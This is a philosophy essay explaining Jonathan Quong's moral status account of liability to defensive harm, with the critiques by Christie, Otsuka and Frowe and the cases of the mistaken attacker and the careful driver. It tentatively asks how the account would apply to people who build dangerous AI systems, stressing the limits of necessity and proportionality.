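# Quong's Moral Status Account of Liability, Applied to People Who Build Risky AI

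## Liability to defensive harm, and the question it raises about AI builders

Most people accept that the victim of a murderous attack may injure or even kill the attacker, although injuring and killing are usually among the most serious wrongs. Many moral philosophers explain this by saying that the attacker has become liable to defensive harm. Attackers lose a right against some harm through their own conduct, so using that harm to avert the threat does not wrong them. This raises the question of whether people who build an AI system that threatens many lives also lose any of their rights against those who would stop them.

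The answer depends on what makes a person liable. In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Quong defends one answer, the moral status account, which holds that people become liable when they treat others as if those others lacked rights they in fact have. Quong developed the account using examples of householders, motorists and soldiers, and his critics did not have AI developers in mind either. No published work seems to apply it to AI developers, so any verdict on them is an extrapolation that Quong might not accept.

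### What a liable person has lost

*Mortal Mistakes* (Christie 2022), an extended criticism of the book, sets out Quong's definition of liability. A person A is liable to a harm imposed by another person B when A forfeits at least one claim right against B's imposing it, and when imposing it is part of defending someone from a wrongful threat. A claim right puts other people under a duty. My neighbour's right against assault, for example, puts me under a duty not to hit him. Forfeiting a right means losing it through one's own conduct. This differs from waiving a right by consent, which boxers do when they enter the ring.

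A person liable to defensive harm loses the right not to suffer a particular amount of harm for a particular purpose. In Quong's (2013) example in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, Albert is about to break somebody's finger. He is liable to some harm that would prevent this, but not to death. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros adds that a person liable to harm that averts one threat is not thereby liable to harm for other ends. Applied to AI, these limits mean that a builder could lose the right to continue running a dangerous system while keeping every right against bodily injury.

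Calling the loss "forfeiture" does not explain it because, as Tadros points out, saying that someone has forfeited a right against defensive harm is only another way of saying that they are liable. Some philosophers reject the word altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), Kaila Draper holds that attackers never had a right against defensive harm in those circumstances, and so have none to lose. On either view, we still need to explain which conduct makes a person liable.

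Liability is separate from punishment. McMahan (2005) argues in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody needs to die, but liability supplies no such reason. The word "liable" also doesn't imply blame, since philosophers disagree about whether only blameworthy people can be liable.

A court awards legal damages after an injury, whereas defensive harm comes beforehand, to prevent one. McMahan still takes tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, as a model, and he describes his own view as a form of strict liability, which applies however careful a person has been. Tort law is only a loose model, because he thinks a careful driver who injured a pedestrian in a freak accident would be liable to defensive harm but not in tort. An AI company could therefore owe damages for a faulty product although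 none of its staff had lost a moral right against force, or comply with every law although some of them had. Tadros expects the two kinds of liability to share a foundation, and he criticises Quong for allowing that they may not.

Quong treats four consequences of liability to defensive harm as common ground. Harming liable people, within the limits of their liability, does not wrong them, which makes the harm much easier to justify. They have no right to fight back against it, third parties may intervene against them on the victim's side, and nobody owes them compensation. In the textbook example, a jealous man sets out to murder a more successful rival. If the rival throws a grenade at him, the jealous man has no complaint, no claim to compensation and no right to defend himself.

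The four consequences may not always go together. Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, separates losing a right from losing its usual perks, such as the standing to complain or to claim compensation. On his view, a prankster who points a fake gun at someone keeps the right against harm but loses the perks. For AI builders, the third-party consequence probably matters most, because people endangered by an AI system could seldom defend themselves, and public authorities or other outsiders would have to act for them.

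Quong writes in his 2013 paper that liability is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm to be permissible all things considered. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground?* illustrates the difference between liability and permissibility with a skilled parachutist whom a murderer has cornered, and who can either jump to safety or shoot. Most people agree that shooting would be wrong, but philosophers still dispute whether it would wrong *the murderer*. Tadros notes that harming a liable person can also wrong bystanders. So even if some AI builder were liable, it would remain an open question whether anyone may harm that builder, and the limits on defensive force, which exclude unnecessary and excessive harm, would still apply.

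### Justifications that do not need liability

A lesser-evil justification permits someone to override a right that still exists, because doing so prevents substantially greater harm to others. The usual example is a bystander who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. That person keeps the right not to be killed, and their death calls for compensation.

An agent-relative prerogative is a permission to give one's own life extra weight relative to other people's lives. Quong, who explained the idea in an interview with Public Ethics Radio, thinks it can justify defence even against someone who is not liable, such as an unconscious person falling from a cliff onto the defender.

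A personal prerogative or a lesser-evil justification can permit the same act that liability would permit, but the person harmed keeps their rights. On Quong's view the falling person may fight back, because both parties have the same prerogative. A passing stranger has no prerogative to prefer either of them. The lesser-evil justification is the more likely alternative to liability in the AI case, since the threat is to many lives at once. Anyone who used it to justify harming AI builders would need to show that the harm would prevent a much greater one, and would have to concede that the builders kept their rights.

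### Three senses of "permissible"

An act can be permissible on one view of the facts and impermissible on another. Philosophers of self-defence now describe this with terms that Tadros traces to Derek Parfit. An act is *fact-relative* permissible if it is permissible given all the facts, known or not. It is *evidence-relative* permissible if it would be permissible were the facts as the agent's available evidence suggests, and *belief-relative* permissible if it would be permissible were the facts as the agent believes.

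Suppose a host serves a shop-bought cake to a guest with a nut allergy. The label lists no nuts, but the baker made a mistake and the cake contains them. Serving it is permissible relative to the host's evidence and beliefs, but impermissible relative to the facts. Next, suppose the label correctly lists nuts, but the host doesn't read it because they are sure such cakes never contain any. Serving the cake is then permissible only relative to the host's beliefs. Finally, suppose the label lists nuts by mistake, and the host reads it, believes it and serves the cake anyway. Because the cake is harmless, serving it is permissible relative to the facts, but it is impermissible relative to the host's evidence and beliefs.

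Likewise, whether an AI system turns out to be harmless or lethal does not show whether its builders acted permissibly given their evidence.

### Mistaken Attacker and Conscientious Driver

Two stories from McMahan have shaped the debate over who is liable. In the first, which Quong calls Mistaken Attacker, a man's car breaks down at night in a remote area, and he knocks at the nearest house to use the phone. He does not know that his identical twin, a serial killer, has escaped from prison and is hiding nearby. The resident does know, and in Quong's version the authorities have warned that the killer will attack anyone on sight. The resident mistakes the harmless twin for the killer and lunges at him with a knife. The twin can save himself only by using force against the resident.

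In Conscientious Driver, a woman keeps her car in good repair and always drives carefully. One day a freak event sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing up the car with the driver inside.

The resident and the driver are both blameless by stipulation. Each acts permissibly relative to the evidence, and each is about to kill someone who has done nothing to lose the right to life.

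Christie doubts the stipulation that the resident is not at fault. He argues that a person who had heard such a warning would lock the door, and that it looks rash to stab a stranger because of a resemblance when the stranger shows no weapon. Readers who think the resident liable may therefore be responding to a fault that the story rules out. In Quong's second example, which avoids the rashness, soldiers are convincingly tricked into attacking civilians they believe are terrorists. Christie replies that many people already think it worse to harm civilians than soldiers, which could explain the verdict without appealing to liability. His objections show that the two stories are weaker evidence than Quong supposes, but not that a blameless person cannot be liable.

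### Three accounts of who is liable

Kimberly Ferzan defends the culpability account, on which only people who are to blame for a wrongful threat can be liable. Quong describes fully culpable agents as those who, without excuse, intend or foresee the threat or act recklessly or negligently. The resident and the driver are not liable on this account, since neither is at fault. Many philosophers find this too restrictive, because it seems that the twin and the pedestrian may defend themselves. A defender of the account can answer that an agent-relative prerogative permits them to do so, even though the resident and the driver are not liable. Christie makes this reply on behalf of the twin. The prerogative gives outsiders no reason to take the twin's side, but he doubts that people have clear intuitions about outsiders in such a case.

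The responsibility account of McMahan and Michael Otsuka holds people liable, even if they are not to blame, when they are morally responsible, through action that the facts do not justify, for a threat of unjust harm to others. The driver chose to set "a couple of tons of steel rolling" for her own ends, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to other people. Now somebody must bear the resulting harm, which cannot be split. McMahan argues that it is fairer for the driver to bear it, because she took the risk. He admits that the difference between driver and pedestrian is slight, since the pedestrian could also have stayed at home. The account does not hold people liable if they could not have foreseen any danger. If a villain has secretly wired a man's telephone to a bomb, the man is not liable for making a call, because telephoning is not a risky kind of act. Critics such as Seth Lazar reply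 that taking a small, ordinary risk and having bizarre bad luck is not enough to make anyone lose the right to life.

Quong's moral status account holds the resident liable, as the responsibility account does, but not the driver, in agreement with the culpability account. On Quong's view, liability depends on whether the act, judged by the evidence, could be permissible only if its victim lacked a right. The justification for the resident's attack depends on the twin having lost his right against harm, which he hasn't. According to Quong, careful driving can be justified without assuming that pedestrians lack such a right.

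| Account | What makes a person liable | Mistaken Attacker: the resident | Conscientious Driver: the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for a wrongful threat | Not liable | Not liable |
| Responsibility | Knowingly taking a risk of wrongful harm that then comes about | Liable | Liable |
| Moral status | Acting as if someone lacked a right they have | Liable | Not liable |

These verdicts concern only liability. Quong thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver, but he bases this on her prerogative to prefer her own life. Tadros thinks the driver is liable to some harm but not to death, and that a lesser-evil justification covers the remaining harm. He also thinks every simple formula will fail, because too many considerations bear on what a person owes to others. That is a reason to treat the table as a summary of the disagreement and to expect hard borderline cases.

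### The AI builders in question

An AI builder differs from the resident and the driver because the system would do the harm, perhaps long after the builder's involvement ended. That alone does not rule out liability. McMahan imagines an official whose specious legal arguments have made a policy of torture possible. He thinks the official is liable to proportionate harm if that is the victim's only way to escape, even though someone else would carry out the torture. He denies that a murderer's mother is liable for having had a child, because the killings do not trace back to her act in the right way. A person who trains and releases a dangerous system seems more like the official than the mother, but how much more depends on what the system does unprompted and what other people do with it.

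The harder question is what the builder knew and did about the risk. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threateners" for people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being culpable. They include people who reasonably but falsely believe that a risky activity will cause no wrongful harm. Some AI researchers may fit this description because their evidence supports the mistaken view that their system is safe. Others ignore strong warnings from their own tests or from colleagues. Still others accept that the risk is large but carry on for reasons such as the benefits they expect, the belief that a rival would build the system anyway, or the thought that the people at risk would consent.

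## The three conditions of Quong's account

Quong turns the moral status account into a definition with three clauses in *The Morality of Defensive Force*, and Christie builds his criticism around it. In slightly simplified wording, a person, A, is liable to defensive harm for an act when:

- (a) on A's evidence, the act is permissible only on the assumption that some other person, B, lacks a moral right that people normally have;
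- (b) B does in fact have that right; and
- (c) B therefore faces a threat, or an apparent threat, to her rights.

Quong writes that people make themselves liable if and only if they treat others in this way, so anyone who falls outside the definition keeps all their rights against defensive harm. Ignoring a person's rights counts, and so does treating those rights as weaker than they are. Quong also applies clause (a) to acts that are impermissible on the evidence, provided they could have been permissible only if the victim lacked rights. The words "apparent threat" in clause (c) extend it to people who bluff, for example with an unloaded gun.

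Clause (b) commits Quong to the view that liable people always threaten to wrong someone. Bowen (2025), in *In defense of no one*, finds the same commitment in several other theories of liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bowen and James Goodrich reject it and argue that acting impermissibly is enough for liability even when nobody's rights are threatened. They think, for instance, that someone who threatens a consenting victim can be liable. On Quong's definition, a victim who has really consented no longer has the right, so the threatener does not meet clause (b) and is not liable.

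Quong had already defended the central idea in an article, *Liability to Defensive Harm* (2012), but later changed its foundation. In the article he judged theories of liability by how well they fitted ideas about justice. In the book he holds that liability comes simply from failing to respect other people's rights, and no longer derives it from a fair way of sharing losses.

This change matters when several people contribute to one threat. McMahan, who does start from fairness, thinks that if the burden of preventing a harm cannot be divided, the most responsible person should bear all of it. Many people help build an AI system, so for McMahan one engineer's liability could depend on how responsible the others were, whereas Quong's clauses apply to each person's act separately.

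### The clauses applied to Mistaken Attacker

The resident in Mistaken Attacker has evidence that makes it permissible, as self-defence, to lunge with a knife at the man at the door. To find out what this permission depends on, Quong proposes removing only the evidence that the target is liable. Without the warning and the resemblance, the man is a stranger who knocked on a door during a storm, and stabbing him would be impermissible. The permission therefore depended on the assumption that he had forfeited his right against attack, so the resident's act satisfies clause (a).

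The twin has only knocked, hoping to use the phone, so he still has his right and clause (b) is true. His resemblance to a killer doesn't change this, because Quong thinks that forfeiting a right depends on what the right-holder has done, not on other people's evidence about it. Clause (c) is also true, because the knife threatens that right.

The resident is therefore liable to defensive harm. He is not permitted to fight back if the twin resists, even though the resistance would look to him like the murderous attack he feared.

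### What the evidence supports and what the agent assumes

Christie argues that the word "assumption" in clause (a) cannot refer to something that A assumes, although it seems to. If A assumes without any evidence that B has forfeited a right, A's evidence still does not permit the act. Similarly, a person who takes someone else's pencil cannot make this permissible by assuming that the owner doesn't mind. If A's evidence does indicate that B has forfeited the right, it permits the act whether or not A assumes anything. Christie therefore rewrites the clause so that the permissibility of the act depends on *the evidence* that B lacks a right.

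Quong's variations on Mistaken Attacker support this reading. In both, the man at the door is a non-responsible threat, meaning someone who endangers others without being morally responsible for it, for instance because somebody has drugged him against his will. Quong told Public Ethics Radio that such a person cannot violate anyone's rights, any more than a falling boulder can. A victim who resists him must therefore rely on the agent-relative prerogative.

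In the first variation, the resident's evidence still indicates that a murderer is at the door, but he believes, without good reason, that the man is an involuntarily drugged attacker. He therefore thinks he is harming someone who has kept his rights, and is relying only on the prerogative. Quong says the resident is still liable, because his evidence gives him no reason to think the man is a non-responsible threat. The only justification his evidence supports is that the man has forfeited his rights.

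In the second variation, misleading evidence indicates that the man has been drugged. The resident believes it and lunges. Quong accepts that the resident is not liable, because the justification available to him never depended on the twin lacking a right.

| Case | The resident's evidence about the man at the door | The resident's belief | Is the resident liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken Attacker | A murderer | A murderer | Yes |
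| First variation | A murderer | A drugged man who is not responsible | Yes |
| Second variation | A drugged man who is not responsible | A drugged man who is not responsible | No |

The twin is equally innocent in all three cases, and the knife is equally dangerous to him. In the second variation he can presumably still defend himself by appealing to his own prerogative, but an outsider could no longer cite the resident's liability as a reason to take his side. It is strange that the twin's claim to outside help depends on what someone else had reason to think about him.

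Christie objects that the evidence reading also lets some malicious people escape liability. He imagines a runaway trolley that seems to be heading for five trapped people. Albert could divert it onto a side-track, where it would kill Betty. Albert hates Betty, ignores the apparent danger to the five, and diverts the trolley in order to kill her. The five were never in danger. Albert's evidence supported a lesser-evil justification for diverting the trolley, and that justification does not require Betty to lack any right. On this reading, clause (a) is therefore false and Albert is not liable, although he meant to commit murder. Christie says that in ordinary language Albert certainly treats Betty with less respect than he owes her. The culpability account can hold him liable.

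Quong excludes beliefs and motives because he thinks a right against harm is a claim that other people's behaviour, not their attitudes, should meet reasonable standards that the public could in principle check. A victim should not need to know someone's beliefs or motives to tell whether that person is threatening her rights.

Christie replies that victims often cannot discover a threatener's evidence either, and that the evidence available to a person depends partly on what the person already knows, which is a mental state. He admits that victims may also be unable to tell whether a threatener is culpable, so neither account has the advantage. But he thinks a misjudgement has worse consequences on Quong's account, because someone who reasonably mistakes an innocent person for a liable one becomes liable too, whereas the culpability account excuses the mistake.

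The malicious trolley case seems to me a real problem for Quong's view, and the appeal to publicly checkable standards explains the problem but doesn't solve it. Two AI researchers who had the same test results and released the same system would likewise receive the same verdict, even if one cared about the public and the other despised it.

### Why the mistaken person should bear the cost

Quong's main argument for the account starts from the idea that people normally owe one another equal concern and respect, which includes honouring one another's rights. Someone whose act is justifiable only if another person has fewer rights than normal is acting as if that person counted for less, which Quong describes as going out on a "moral limb". If the other person turns out to have their rights after all, Quong thinks it is reasonable for the one who went out on the limb to lose rights, rather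 than the innocent person now under threat.

This argument does not depend on the resident being to blame. One of two people has to bear the harm from a mistake. The resident has done something to the twin that only the twin's guilt could have justified, while the twin has not acted as if the resident lacked any rights. Quong thinks this difference is enough to decide who should be liable.

Lang (2022), in *Defensive Liability and the Moral Status Account*, calls the emphasis on this "as if" condition "morally undermotivated". One reason to share his doubt is that the resident gave the man at the door all the consideration the evidence seemed to call for, and would have treated anyone else the same way on the same evidence, so it is hard to see what equality he denied. Quong could answer that the resident owed the twin whatever the twin's actual conduct entitled him to, even if there was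 good evidence of guilt. This explains how the resident could wrong the twin, but it is less clear that it explains why the resident should lose his own right to life for a blameless wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another criticism from David Clark, who argues that the most plausible interpretation of treating someone "as if" they lacked rights supports Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account. On Thomson's view, a person is liable if they will otherwise violate someone's right, even if they are not acting at all. A woman whom the wind blows down a well onto somebody at the bottom would be liable, which Quong denies. If Clark is correct, Quong needs a further reason not to extend liability that far.

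### The father under duress and the duped soldiers

Quong also supports his account by arguing against the culpability account. In one of his cases, a terrorist group kidnaps Albert's son and threatens to torture and kill him unless Albert kills ten innocent government officials. Quong says that even if we cannot blame Albert for going ahead, it is very counterintuitive that he would not be liable to defensive harm. The moral status account is supposed to imply that Albert is liable, because he could be permitted to kill the officials only if they lacked their rights.

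Christie first questions whether Albert is beyond blame, given that he decides to kill ten people he knows are innocent. He then suggests that we may confuse being blameworthy with being open to blame from a particular person. Someone who would have done the same as Albert has no standing to condemn him, but Albert could still be blameworthy. Christie proposes that a person is culpable if they knowingly do what they believe to be wrong. The criminal law takes a similar approach, since duress is not usually a defence to murder or attempted murder.

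These replies succeed if duress reduces Albert's blame without removing it, which seems plausible when saving his son means that ten other people die. The case would be harder for Christie if the terrorists demanded something that almost nobody could refuse. Even then, it would not favour Quong over McMahan and Otsuka, because Albert knows what he is doing and so is also liable on the responsibility account.

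In Duped Soldiers, a convincing deception leads soldiers to attack a village of civilians, so the soldiers do not knowingly do wrong. A peacekeeping force knows the truth and can prevent the attack only by killing the soldiers. Quong finds it obvious that the force should intervene, even if it must kill considerably more soldiers than the number of civilians it would save.

The case is stronger evidence for liability than Mistaken Attacker because it rules out other explanations for why the killing is permissible. The twin could appeal to a prerogative to favour his own life, but the peacekeepers cannot, because they are outsiders whose lives are not in danger. They also cannot appeal to the lesser evil, since they would kill more people than they would save. If they may shoot, the most obvious explanation is that the soldiers have lost their right to life by attacking the village, even though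 they are not to blame.

Christie suggests that people may simply think it worse to harm civilians than soldiers. He adds that peacekeepers usually have an explicit mandate to protect civilians, which may give them a duty that other people lack. A fairer test would involve neither uniforms nor mandates. For example, a passer-by might learn that twelve deceived civilians are about to blow up a house with five innocent people inside, and that the only way to stop them is to kill all twelve. I think the passer-by's permission to kill is much less obvious than the peacekeepers', so Christie is right that Duped Soldiers does not refute the culpability account. It would help Quong if people still favoured the five in this case.

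Quong's remaining argument against the culpability account is that in other areas people can be responsible without being to blame. Courts, for example, can make people pay for harm they caused blamelessly. Christie replies that such rules are more like a convention for regulating risky activities. They vary between jurisdictions without seeming immoral, and people can insure against having to pay, whereas it makes little sense to insure against losing one's right to life. Since Quong allows that the two kinds of liability may rest on different foundations, the analogy gives his account little support.

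### Gambling with other people's rights

Quong compares mistaken attackers to gamblers. He writes that we sometimes gamble with the rights of others by acting in ways that we ought to know would be wrong unless those others lacked certain rights. It makes no sense to blame us for this, but we may forfeit some of our own rights by taking such risks. He uses the comparison to defend an awkward feature of his account. If two residents each stab a man at the door on identical evidence, and one man is the killer and the other is the twin, only the resident who stabs the twin becomes liable. Quong accepts that his account leaves room for this kind of bad moral luck.

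Supporters of the responsibility account also speak of moral gambles, but they include any activity the agent knows is risky, even careful driving. Quong has in mind only people who gamble that others lack a right.

Christie thinks the comparison with gambling fails. Someone who gambles with another person's money without permission deserves blame, and rights are more valuable than money. If mistaken attackers really gambled with other people's rights, they ought to be blameworthy, but Quong denies that they are. A gambler who loses your money also does not thereby lose any of his own. Christie suspects that Quong has confused what the gambler bets on with what he stakes. The resident bets that the man at the door has forfeited his right to life. For the bet to explain why the resident becomes liable, his stake would have to be his own right to life. But saying that he stakes his own right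 only describes how luck affects liability on Quong's view, without showing that this is fair.

Ordinary gamblers have to accept their losses because they chose to play. People who believe that a murderer is attacking them have no comparable choice, since never using defensive force would amount to pacifism and could get them or others killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an even harder case, in which a parent has strong evidence that the man at the door is about to murder their child. The parent seems morally required to use force, and it looks unfair for them to forfeit any rights by doing what is, on the evidence, their duty. Quong defends the opposite view in his book, *The Morality of Defensive Force*, and replies to three critics, Christie, Lisa Hecht and Jonathan Parry, in an article of the same title (Quong 2023).

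I find the objection about the stake convincing, and it leaves Quong relying on the argument from equal respect. The objection about choice is weaker for AI builders than for householders. Someone who works on a risky system can usually stop without being murdered, so they are more like a person who chooses to gamble at cards. Even so, they are gambling in Quong's sense only if their justification depends on other people lacking rights.

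### The account as a procedure

Quong's clauses, his method of removing the evidence of liability and Christie's reading of "assumption" together give a test that works for any risky act:

1. Identify the act and the people whom it might foreseeably harm.
2. Set out the evidence available to the agent at the time. Ignore the agent's motives and unsupported beliefs, and any facts that came to light only later.
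3. Decide whether the act was permissible on that evidence. If it was, remove only the evidence that the people at risk lacked a right or had a weaker one. If the act remains permissible, the agent is not liable. If it becomes impermissible, clause (a) is true.
4. If the act was impermissible from the start, ask whether it could have been permissible only if those people had lacked a right. Quong treats such acts as satisfying clause (a) too, though Christie disputes how he does so.
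5. Check whether the people at risk really have the right in question. If they have forfeited it or consented to the risk, clause (b) is false and the agent is not liable.
6. Check whether they face a threat, or an apparent threat, to that right. If they do, the agent is liable to some defensive harm, and the amount depends on what is necessary and proportionate.

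## How a risk can be imposed without treating people as rightless

Without the evidence of liability, the resident's attack in Mistaken Attacker would be impermissible. Removing such evidence changes nothing for the careful motorist in Conscientious Driver, who had none against the pedestrian but did know that every trip carries a tiny risk of killing somebody. Quong therefore has to explain why her trip was permissible on her evidence, and his explanation can't depend on pedestrians having weaker rights than other people. Otherwise she would be liable for the same reason as the resident.

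### Why careful driving is permissible

Quong thinks that a harmful act can be permissible on the evidence in two ways. Sometimes the evidence indicates that the victim has lost a claim or has a weaker one, as the warning about the serial killer does. In other cases the agent has no such evidence about anybody, but the correct moral theory permits acts of that type despite the risk. That theory already gives fair weight to the claims of everyone at risk, so people who rely on the permission treat nobody as having less than full rights.

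He argues that careful driving is permissible as a general practice because it meets three conditions:

- The risk is fairly spread. It does not fall much more heavily on some groups than on others.
- The harm is incidental. It is a side effect of driving, and neither the driver's aim nor her means.
- The benefits make the risk acceptable. A careful trip has only an extremely small chance of injuring anyone, while everybody gains a great deal from a general permission to drive.

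The condition about incidental harm already separates the driver from the resident. The driver would have reached the cinema even if the pedestrian had stayed at home, so the harm is incidental to the trip. The resident hopes to save his own life by wounding the man at the door, so the harm is his means of survival. In Russian roulette the risk is the point of the game, so it isn't incidental either.

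Quong emphasizes that people without cars also benefit from driving. They travel in buses and friends' cars, lorries bring them goods, and their economies depend on it. If only drivers benefited while pedestrians died, pedestrians could complain that they were being sacrificed for other people's convenience, and it would be hard to argue that their claims had been given full weight.

Quong concludes that pedestrians have no right that careful drivers stay at home. A careful driver therefore doesn't act as if the pedestrian lacked a right that she has, and it would be unreasonable to hold the driver liable for bad luck. He finds it even harder to accept that an ambulance driver who loses control on the way to hospital is liable, since morality may have required the journey. The pedestrian's prerogative still permits her to throw the grenade, but the driver has a prerogative too, so Quong thinks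 the driver may kill the pedestrian to stop her.

### Rights as reasonable demands

This verdict depends on Quong's theory of rights, which holds that people have a right against a harmful act only when they can reasonably demand that others refrain from it. In a debate with the philosopher Helen Frowe, which the Aristotelian Society's *The morality of defensive harm* summarises, Quong rejects the *fact-relative view* of rights against harm. On that view, whether one person infringes another's right depends only on what will in fact happen, whatever the evidence suggests.

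Quong illustrates the theory with a case called Day's End, in which B flips a light switch, unaware that this will cause an explosion that badly burns A. On the fact-relative view, B infringes A's right because the explosion will burn her. Quong thinks A has no right that B leave the switch alone. B cannot tell the dangerous switch from the harmless ones, so he could be sure of sparing A only by never turning on a light. Nobody can reasonably demand that, given how unlikely any particular switch is to hurt anyone.

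Quong lists what makes such demands reasonable in a principle he calls the Revised Harm Thesis. Whether A can demand that B refrain from a harmful act depends on considerations that include:

1. how important B's activity is;
2. how much it would cost B to refrain;
3. whether B had enough opportunity to avoid facing the choice; and
4. whether A had enough opportunity to stay out of harm's way.

He does not present the list as complete. In Day's End, the thesis favours B on most points. Light is useful, giving it up would be a great burden, and people can hardly avoid situations in which they need it. A has no chance to escape the explosion, which counts in her favour, but not enough to give her the right. Her claim would be stronger if B had good evidence that this particular switch was dangerous. He could then prevent the harm by spending one evening in the dark, and A could reasonably demand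 that he do so.

Quong also holds that if a person has no right against someone imposing a risk on her, she has no right against the resulting harm. So when the car veers off the road, the pedestrian has no right that the driver not hit her, and she can appeal only to her prerogative. Much of the criticism concerns this step. In the debate, Frowe answered that a narrower right against harm would deal with some of Quong's problem cases without making rights depend on evidence. She also held that victims may defend themselves against people whose justification is only evidence-relative. Quong replied to Frowe, Otsuka and Susanne Burri together in 2022, so the book does not contain all his replies to the objections that follow.

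### Whether the twin ever had the right

The limits on what people can reasonably demand may protect the resident as well as the driver. Otsuka (2022), in *If One Can't Lose Such a Right in These Circumstances*, asks how anybody could reasonably demand that the resident not use force when all his evidence indicates that a murderer will kill him unless he strikes first. If nobody could, the twin had no right against the attack on Quong's theory. Clause (b) would then be false, and the resident would not be liable.

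Quong anticipates the objection by separating two questions. The first is whether people in general have a claim against acts of a certain type, which he thinks we should answer by considering what we can reasonably demand. Nobody can reasonably demand that people on a busy city street speak only in whispers, for example, so nobody has a right to that much quiet. The second is whether a particular person has waived, transferred or forfeited a claim. He answers this by looking only at the person's conduct, mainly because this gives people more effective control over their own rights. The twin has a right not to be stabbed because people in general have one, and he cannot forfeit it by knocking on a door.

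Otsuka grants that forfeiture depends on conduct and uses this against Quong. If an innocent person can't lose the right by looking exactly like a killer, then a right that holds even in such cases puts an unreasonable burden on anyone in the resident's position. By Quong's standard, that is a reason to deny that people have the right in those cases.

He adds that an innocent person has only a very small chance of meeting a conscientious defender who has strong but misleading evidence. Quong says that very small risks from everyday acts do not contravene anyone's rights, and the same reasoning seems to apply to the resident's act.

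Otsuka also doubts that control over rights can justify treating the two questions differently. People ultimately want control over their lives, and someone who never had a right against an attack is no better protected than someone who lost the right by accident. If control is a reason for making forfeiture depend on the facts, it is also a reason for making the existence of rights depend on the facts, which Quong denies.

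Quong has a good answer to the argument from small risks. His three conditions require the harm to be incidental, but the harm the resident does with his knife is a means of saving his own life. The argument from the burden on the resident is harder to answer because it uses Quong's own reasoning about Day's End. B cannot tell dangerous switches from harmless ones, and the resident cannot tell the twin from the killer. Each could be sure of not harming an innocent person only by giving up something important. Quong therefore needs to explain why ignorance should help B and not the resident.

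Quong could insist that we settle which rights people have before considering any evidence that a particular person has forfeited them. His test for clause (a) sets that evidence aside, and without it the demand that people not stab strangers on the doorstep is reasonable. This order has some merit, since otherwise apparent guilt would remove a right as effectively as real guilt, and forfeiture would no longer depend on what people do. But Quong supports the order mainly by appealing to control, and Otsuka's reply to that appeal is convincing.

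Quong also argues that the resident could not complain if the twin had to break his arms to survive. Otsuka replies that the driver could not complain about a broken arm either. A broken arm is much less bad than a death, so a lesser-evil justification is enough in both cases. The example therefore does not show that the resident is liable and the driver is not.

So Otsuka's objection defeats Quong's reason for treating the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that the resident keeps his right to life. Otsuka thinks the resident and the driver are both liable, and he doubts that reasonable demands determine which rights people have.

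Burri (2021), in *Defensive Liability*, also doubts that the demand on the resident is reasonable. She allows that it might be reasonable to ask him to stop if someone could clear up the misunderstanding. On Quong's view, however, the demand is reasonable even when the person making it knows no more than the resident does.

### Whether one trip can borrow the benefits of all driving

Otsuka uses the driver to defend the resident, whereas Frowe argues that Quong has not justified what the driver does. She objects that Quong measures risks and benefits on different scales. He counts only the risk of the particular trip, so nobody can excuse driving on a dangerously icy road by saying that driving is usually safe. Yet he counts the benefits of the whole practice of driving, including bus services and deliveries that have nothing to do with a trip to the cinema. Frowe asks why, if such large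 benefits counted towards each trip, they would justify only trips with a very low risk.

She thinks that the benefits of an act can justify only the risks of that act. In her example, damage at a power station is causing dangerous surges of electricity, and a surgeon can save a patient only by turning on the light in the operating theatre. Turning it on has a 0.01 chance of giving somebody else moderate burns. Even if saving the patient justifies that risk, it doesn't follow that a person at home may impose the same risk to light the hall, though both flip switches. Other people's experience with switches is at most evidence of how risky it will be to flip the next one.

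Frowe then compares a driver going to the cinema, a rider out on her horse, and a hunter shooting legally. Each expects an afternoon of moderate entertainment, and each outing has a one in 100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life as a side effect. Frowe concludes that all three have the same justification. Grocery deliveries by lorry don't strengthen the driver's justification, and the hunter's is no weaker even if the practice of firing guns does more harm than good overall.

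The comparison is persuasive for a single outing, but Quong has a reason to look at practices. If 100,000 people each took such an outing, we would expect about one of them to threaten a pedestrian's life. No individual could foresee that their own trip would do so, but a society that allows driving can foresee that some trips will, and it needs to justify that permission to the people who will die. The general benefits of driving seem relevant to that justification.

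Frowe considers a similar defence, that monitoring people's reasons for driving might be too burdensome, so it might be best to let everyone drive for any reason as long as they drive carefully. She replies that the burden of preventing unjustified risks does not make those risks justified, just as respect for somebody's privacy does not justify whatever they do in private. She is right about enforcement, but Quong's theory concerns what people can demand of one another, and a demand to weigh up the benefits of every trip would be a burden even if no one enforced it. Frowe herself allows that avoiding a tiresome calculation can sometimes justify imposing a very small risk.

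No such calculation is needed for a man who drives carefully to his wife's house in order to murder her. Frowe says that he wrongs the pedestrians he passes by exposing them to even a tiny risk for that purpose, although it would be disproportionate for them to kill him over it. She says the same about a person who imposes a risk for no reason, not even amusement. The general benefits of driving don't justify the risk either of them imposes. Her objection therefore shows that the type of activity alone cannot settle the matter.

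But it doesn't show that the driver on her way to the cinema is liable. If the entertainment she expects is enough to justify a risk of one in 100,000, her justification does not assume that pedestrians lack rights. Frowe needs a further argument that the driver is liable, and she bases it on who should bear the harm when a risk goes wrong.

### Tigers, frisbees and who bears the cost

Quong classes some activities, such as keeping tigers, as abnormally risky. He suggests that these may be permissible only with an arrangement for sharing the costs fairly. For example, taxes might compensate people injured by a tiger whose owner was not negligent. Careful driving is permissible without such an arrangement because it benefits everyone.

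Frowe points out that many activities belong to neither group. Horse-riding, cycling and throwing a frisbee in a park are not especially dangerous, but most of the benefits go to the people who take part. A frisbee game isn't very important, players could easily do something else, and bystanders could escape the risk only by avoiding parks. Under the Revised Harm Thesis, the four considerations therefore suggest that bystanders may demand an end to the game, which is absurd. Frowe also doubts that keeping tigers is a special category. If a tiger has a 0.00001 chance of hurting anyone, she thinks its owner needs no more justification than someone who imposes an equal risk by driving.

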